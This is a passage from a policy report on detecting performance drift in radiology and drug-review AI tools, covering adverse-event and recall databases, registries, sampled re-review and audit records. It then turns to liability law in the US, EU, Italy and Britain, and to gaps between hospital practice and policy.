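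The recall rate wouldn't reveal this problem sooner. If the programme normally recalls 5% of women, or 1,000 a year, losing those 12 would only reduce the number to 988. The recall rate works well for detecting the kind of drift seen in Google's system. If the AI's flags doubled from 5% to 10% of women, the weekly count in this programme would rise from about 19, with a standard deviation of about 4, to about 38.

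Three other counts give a clearer signal of lost sensitivity:

| What the programme counts | At 80% sensitivity | At 70% sensitivity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found in a year | 96 | 84 | 10 |
| Interval cancers among the same women | 24 | 36 | 5 |
| Cancers found in a year by ten such programmes | 960 | 840 | 31 |
| Cancers found in a fixed test set of 500 | 400 | 350 | None, if the images stay the same |

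**Interval cancers** rise by half, which is more than twice the standard deviation. With the same kind of limit, the programme would detect the problem about two times in three from the women screened in a single year. But if it screens women every two years, the last of these cancers will appear three years after the drift began. Radiologists can also look at each woman's earlier mammogram and the AI's score for it, which may show what kind of cancer the model is missing.

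**A test set** of old mammograms with known outcomes gives results the same day. The images don't change, so any difference in the results must come from the software. This makes a test set ideal for checking an update to the AI, but it can't detect the effect of a new scanner until the programme has collected and added enough images from it, which takes time. For a precise estimate of sensitivity, the study of Google's system recommends about 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, roughly two years' worth for this programme.

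Pooling data from ten programmes that use the same software would make the fall detectable within a year, because 120 fewer cancers is almost four standard deviations. But if only one programme had the problem, the total would fall from 960 to 948, which is well within ordinary variation, so someone also has to compare the sites.

### What regulators and professional bodies collect

#### Adverse-event reports

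In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most of the reports concerned a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so they contain little about radiology.

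The reports also lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, and 73% left out whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The database listed two deaths, but the reports described both as unrelated to the device.

Better forms wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the system collects individual events while drift usually appears only across many patients. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, its estimate may still have been right. If it gives 100 people an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk, but no single case would prompt a report. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report changes in training data and conditions of use every three months. This would help with changes that makers know about, but a maker may never hear that a hospital has upgraded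 its scanner.

#### Recalls

A recall can mean correcting a device, for example with a software fix, or removing it from the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Thirty of the 43 were among the 692 radiology devices. The researchers also searched the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries and found 179, covering 39 of the devices.

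A search found no matching MAUDE report or European notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search may have missed some matches because company names differ between databases, but hospitals shouldn't rely on public reports for early warning.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Hospitals should therefore monitor newly cleared products especially closely.

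Recall figures are a poor measure of drift. Many of these devices combine software with hardware, and the hardware may have caused the recall. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12% of such combinations but only 2% of standalone software. A maker can also correct a model through an ordinary update without labeling it a recall.

#### The FDA's work on real-world performance

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency proposed no new requirements, but it asked what hospitals and companies measure, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls.

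On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from American hospitals, publish the results on a web dashboard and test some devices itself. Hospitals can join until March 2027. If the 12 months start only then, the first full year of results can't arrive before spring 2028. The project could give hospitals their first public comparison of how the same product performs at different sites, although hospitals that volunteer may be better than average at monitoring AI.

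#### Radiology registries

A registry collects results from many hospitals. Brady and colleagues want AI registries to record the model's result alongside the radiologist's report, the scanner, the scanning method, the radiation dose and some patient details. In their example, a hospital notices that a model that detects bleeding in the brain has become less accurate. The registry data show that the problem is limited to one CT scanner and began after a software upgrade.

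A registry is more useful than adverse-event reports for finding drift because it also counts the cases in which nothing went wrong. Its main weakness is that it usually uses the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so it can't detect a cancer that both the radiologist and the model missed unless someone adds later diagnoses.

In 2024, few hospitals had the software to send data to a registry automatically, and the societies doubted that many would join unless regulators required it. A hospital can make joining a registry part of its purchase contract and ask the maker to cover the cost.

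### Monitoring at a drug regulator

The FDA's device centre has suggested sampled review for generative devices. The drug centre could check its own reviewers' work in a similar way. No drug regulator is known to publish results from such a programme.

Software would choose a random sample of AI-assisted safety summaries for re-review after reviewers had finished with them, so that nobody knew in advance which work would be checked. A second scientist would receive the same question and source documents, but not the AI's output or the first reviewer's text, because a convincing summary could mislead both reviewers. The second scientist would list the main findings, and a third person would compare that list with the original AI output and the signed review.

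The comparison can show which errors the reviewer corrected and which reached the signed document. If the AI's output has become worse but the signed reviews have not, reviewers are still catching the errors, though checking probably takes them longer. If more signed reviews contain AI errors, the regulator should stop using the tool for that task until it finds out why. The regulator should also check a sample of reviews written without AI, because human reviewers make mistakes too.

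If each re-review takes 8 hours, a hundred a year would take 800 hours, about half of one person's job. If 10 of the 100 signed summaries contained a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not a gradual one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the regulator would need about 430 re-reviews before the change and another 430 after it. When the regulator knows a change is coming, it would do better to rerun its blind test on past applications first, and then sample more heavily for the first few months.

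Staff would log every AI error they noticed, including those they corrected before signing. Each entry would include the task, the model version, the prompt, the type of document, the kind of error and its severity. The system should automatically save the output and the passages it retrieved, because a reviewer who reruns the prompt later may get a different answer.

A log has some of the same weaknesses as MAUDE. It contains only the errors that people noticed and reported, and a fall in entries could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Managers should compare the number of entries with how often staff used the tool, and shouldn't use the log to punish people.

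The random sample can show how complete the log is. If re-reviewers find ten AI errors, including ones the first reviewer corrected, and only four are already in the log, staff are probably recording fewer than half. Ten errors are too few for a precise figure, but the log can still show what went wrong. For example, if it contains six wrong numbers from the same kind of scanned table, the regulator would know to check those tables first.

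Some errors will be found only after a drug is on sale. When a regulator adds a serious warning to a drug's label, it can check whether the data in the original application already showed the danger. If so, the AI's saved output will show whether the AI left it out or the reviewer overlooked it.

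## Fixing who answers for errors and checking that the rules are followed

If AI contributes to a missed cancer, the patient may have a claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the software's maker. In drug review, a sponsor or patient group that objects to a decision usually asks a court to overturn it rather than to award damages. In both cases, the outcome depends on records that have to exist before anything goes wrong.

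### Radiologist, hospital or maker

In the United States, a patient who sues a radiologist for malpractice has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful colleague would have done, and that the lapse caused the harm. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that this standard may come to include AI. If most radiologists use software to look for brain bleeds, one who doesn't may seem careless.

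A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as installing a model without training anyone to use it. A maker can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings. FDA clearance doesn't usually protect the maker, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) process doesn't block claims under state law.

Contracts can shift the blame, however. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That defence would be much weaker for software that reports mammograms on its own, since no doctor makes a decision about the scan.

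The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a governance framework for clinical AI agents in October 2026. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework binds nobody, but it is a sensible way to think about a missed diagnosis. These invented cases apply it to radiology:

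| What the records show | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The radiologist dismissed a correct flag without looking at the marked area | Radiologist |
| The hospital used a model tested only on adults to read children's scans | Hospital |
| Managers required staff to use the model and allowed too little time to check it | Hospital |
| The maker changed the model without telling customers, and it began to miss more cancers | Maker |

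Without records, all four cases look the same. A radiologist signed a report, and the report was wrong.

### The 2026 debate in the United States

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals to answer for errors by products they force doctors to use, Bettelheim reports. The policy also seeks to protect doctors who decline to use a tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. An earlier AMA proposal targeted indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

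The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor can't see, such as a treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor has no way to check. The argument is weaker for a mark on an X-ray, because the radiologist can check the image. If the law protected doctors whether they followed AI or rejected it, they would have less legal reason to check it carefully. A law could avoid this by protecting only doctors who can show that they made a reasonable check.

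Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take responsibility for monitoring, and say that flaws are hard to find because many systems are opaque. Device makers oppose monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk, as they did in earlier comments to the FDA. Congress hasn't chosen between them. The PATIENT AI Act, the Senate discussion draft, would only convene a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

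California has gone further with AB 1979, which from January 1, 2027 will require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. It will also bar them from letting AI perform clinical functions that only licensed professionals may legally perform (Sheppard, 2026, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*). Interpreting a mammogram is presumably such a function, so AB 1979 would probably rule out autonomous triage in California.

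A second California law, SB 503, takes effect on the same day. Developers will have to give hospitals a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks, along with documents on training data, performance and bias. Hospitals will have to monitor the system's effects, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a third bill, AB 2575. It would have stopped those who develop, choose or deploy clinical AI from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between their own fault and the harm. Newsom objected to other parts of the bill, partly because the labor commissioner lacks medical expertise. He urged legislators to return to the subject, so a narrower bill may address superseding causes again.

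### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who held the radiologist liable, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI:

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
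| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were much less likely to blame the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong. When they learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who blamed a radiologist for dismissing a correct brain bleed flag fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong cut the share from half to a third.

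A hospital that has tested its model on local patients can give a court the model's real false-alarm rate. Without that test, it has only the maker's figures. In the earlier example of a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, 11 of every 12 alarms were false. A jury that knows this may more easily understand why a careful radiologist dismissed an alarm.

In a second experiment, with 282 participants, the researchers varied how the radiologist worked (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's output than if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should lower legal risk when the radiologist still misses something. The software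 would have to save the first reading with a time stamp so that the radiologist could prove it happened.

Participants in both experiments responded individually to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The lawsuits in both experiments also concerned missed disease, never an unnecessary biopsy that followed a false flag. If radiologists conclude that dismissing a flag is legally dangerous and acting on it is safe, they will send more healthy people for tests.

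### European and British law

A new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into service from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the maker strictly liable, so a patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective, though the maker can still try to prove otherwise (The Legal 500, 2026, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*).

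Under the directive, makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but they lose that defence if the defect came from their own update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Liability is less clear when a hospital upgrades a scanner and the unchanged model starts missing cancers. The maker could blame the hospital, and the hospital could reply that the maker should have anticipated new scanners.

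Products already in use stay under the 1985 rules, so hospitals should record when each product went into service. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft law to implement the directive. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital that has compensated a patient must rely on its contract to recover the money. National law still governs claims against radiologists and hospitals.

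The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, but members of the European Parliament are divided (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has acted on its own, and since September 30, 2026, people harmed by AI there have been able to ask for evidence, benefit from a presumption that the system caused the harm, and sue the liability insurer directly. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* also confirms that the proposed delay to the EU AI Act became law in July, so the Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028.

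In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, warns that doctors could be held fully liable for errors made by software that others built. It wants the government to treat AI as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a similar change in October 2026 but does not expect to report until late 2027. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance in the meantime.

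### What a drug regulator should record

A drug reviewer's signature identifies who is responsible for a document, but it doesn't show what a language model contributed. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* argues that neither internal reviewers nor courts can work out what caused an error if they can't reconstruct which version ran and what it produced. That article concerns hospitals, but the point applies equally to a regulator. For each AI-assisted part of a review, the file should hold:

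| Record | What it would settle in a dispute |
|---|---|
| The task and context of use | Whether staff used the model for something nobody had tested |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether this was the version the regulator tested |
| Documents and passages retrieved, and files that failed to open | Whether the model missed a table or used another company's file |
| The original output | Whether the model or the reviewer introduced an error |
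| Who checked which statements, against what and when | Whether a person verified the finding |
| Corrections and disagreements | Whether the reviewer exercised independent judgement |

Suppose the FDA refuses to approve a drug partly because of three liver injuries, and the sponsor believes that two of the patients never took the drug. With this record, the agency could trace the count to its source in an afternoon. Without it, the sponsor might have to spend heavily answering a false concern generated by the software. Michael Hinckle of the law firm K&L Gates raised this danger with Law360. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, advises sponsors to submit data clear enough to trace an AI-generated finding, and to note any decline in the accuracy of the FDA's messages.

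If a drug review omits two deaths, a patient group challenging the approval needs to know whether the reviewer considered them unimportant or never saw them. The first is a scientific judgement that a court will usually respect, while the second suggests that the agency overlooked evidence. The group can tell which happened only from the AI's original output and the log of checks.

It isn't settled whether the group could get those documents. Agencies commonly withhold internal drafts, and the FDA could argue that a model's output is one. That argument has some merit, because staff may experiment less if every failed prompt might appear in court. The agency could compromise by keeping the full record and briefly stating in each published review which sections AI helped with and how staff checked them.

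AI also affects what outsiders can learn from the FDA. Skadden reports that Elsa helps FDA staff handle public-records requests by checking whether a sponsor has publicly acknowledged an application and whether a request comes from the sponsor or someone else. A mistake could lead the FDA to reveal a confidential application or wrongly deny a request.

### Open legal questions

Susan Lee, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, asked in 2025 how much humans must be involved for a decision to count as the FDA's rather than Elsa's. She also asked whether AI might treat similar applicants differently. The FDA replied to Law360 that its experts keep full responsibility, but a court may still ask whether they verified the output.

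Whether one sponsor's data may be used in another's review is harder to resolve. Hogan Lovells' *FDA launches “Elsa” AI tool to aid drug approvals* asks whether Elsa would have to "forget" one company's application before a reviewer uses the tool on the next. The law limits both the FDA's own use of such data and a sponsor's right to rely on data it doesn't own.

Human reviewers can't forget what they have read either. A reviewer who saw liver damage in one company's unpublished trial will look harder for it in another company's similar drug, and most patients would want that. But a search tool can retrieve the exact dose, test result or manufacturing step, which is more than the general lesson a person remembers. A workable rule might let the tool alert a reviewer to a type of risk without showing them the first company's file. No court is known to have ruled on such an arrangement.

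The FDA's audit trail should show whether Elsa opened a competitor's file during a review. But the agency hasn't said whether it would notify the company that owns the file, and no known public rule requires it to tell sponsors when AI contributed to a finding.

### How hospitals' practice compares with policy

Derek Angus, who led a 2025 summit on medical AI for the journal JAMA, told Medical Brief that the best-evaluated tools "have been least adopted" and that the most widely adopted tools have been evaluated the least.

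Surveys of American hospitals partly support him. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that provided their electronic records. Of those users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias, which is about 40% and 29% of all the hospitals surveyed.

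Practice seems to have improved since then. Federal health IT office figures for 2024 show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and more than 70% of those hospitals reported some evaluation for bias. But a hospital that checked only one of its ten models could truthfully report an evaluation. Both surveys also concern predictions based on health records, such as which patients are likely to be readmitted, so they are only indirect evidence about radiology.

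In 2023, the NHS in England began a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest scans at 66 hospital trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) found that contracting took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the target date for finishing the contracts, 23 of the 66 trusts still weren't using the tools. Busy staff had little time to take part, and old IT systems made the software hard to connect. Some of the delay came from people asking reasonable questions about safety and data, so a faster programme wouldn't necessarily have been better.

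#### Chatbots that nobody approved

Official surveys miss AI that staff use on their own initiative. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of 1,006 British GPs had used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice, but it didn't establish how many had permission. In early 2026, the software company Wolters Kluwer published a survey of about 500 American health workers and administrators. Around 40% knew of colleagues using unapproved AI, and nearly 20% had used it themselves. Wolters Kluwer sells approved alternatives, so it benefits from concern about the problem. People may also underreport their own rule-breaking.

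A ban alone is unlikely to work if the approved tool is slow or doesn't exist. It may also lead staff to hide their chatbot use, so that no record shows a chatbot's part in an error. At a drug regulator, a reviewer who pasted part of an application into a public chatbot could also disclose trade secrets outside the agency.

#### Guidance and accreditation

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed group, issued guidance on AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance was voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation.

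The American College of Radiology started a more specific scheme, ARCH-AI, in 2024. To be recognized, a radiology service needs a group that governs AI, an inventory of its models, a documented process for selecting them, and monitoring of the models in use. Patients and referring doctors can ask whether a service has this recognition. But recognition mainly shows that a service has the right procedures, and a service with all of them could still use a model that misses too many cancers.

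### Why the gap persists

Testing costs money that hospitals would otherwise spend on care. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins, and those with the expertise to build their own models, were more likely to test locally. A small hospital may have nobody who can design a test. It may also reasonably assume that the FDA or a notified body has already done the testing, though the audits of FDA summaries showed that this is often wrong for local performance.

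Speed adds to the problem because a manager can count the hours AI saves this month but can't see the harms that good testing prevents. The FDA's published figures for Elsa likewise cover speed and use but not error rates.

Unclear law may discourage the use of good AI tools as well as careless use. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey from November 2025 in which legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to AI adoption in Europe. Only four countries in the region reported having liability standards for AI.

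### An audit that an outsider could run

Journalists, patient groups and hospital board members can learn a lot by asking for documents, even without technical knowledge. The FDA and NHS trusts have to answer public-records requests, although they can withhold some material. Private American hospitals generally don't, but a board member or large insurer can insist on seeing the documents. An institution may have done the work but refuse to release it, so the requester should first ask whether each document exists, who wrote it and when.

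| Step | Document to request | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use AI | A comparison with more staff, simpler software and current practice | The institution chose the product before defining the problem |
| Defining the use | A written context of use and risk grade, with the approver's name | Staff may use the tool for tasks nobody has assessed |
| Testing | A test plan with pass marks dated before the results, and results by patient group or document type | The institution is relying on the seller's figures or chose its standard afterwards |
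| Human check | Instructions for checking, the time allowed, and the share of planted errors that staff catch | Nobody knows whether the check works |
| Live use | Results from a trial or silent run, including missed cases and omissions | Patients or live applications are the first real test |
| Monitoring | The past year's signals, the limits, and what staff did when a signal crossed one | A serious decline could go unnoticed |
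| Updates | A list of versions with the date of each retest | The version in use may never have passed a test |
| Responsibility | The contract's liability terms and the name of the person who can switch the tool off | The institution may have accepted the maker's risk, and nobody may act quickly in a crisis |

The requester should then pick one recent AI-assisted case at random and ask an independent person with access to confidential files to trace it from the model's output to the signed report. If staff can't say which version of the model ran or who checked the result, they aren't following the policy.
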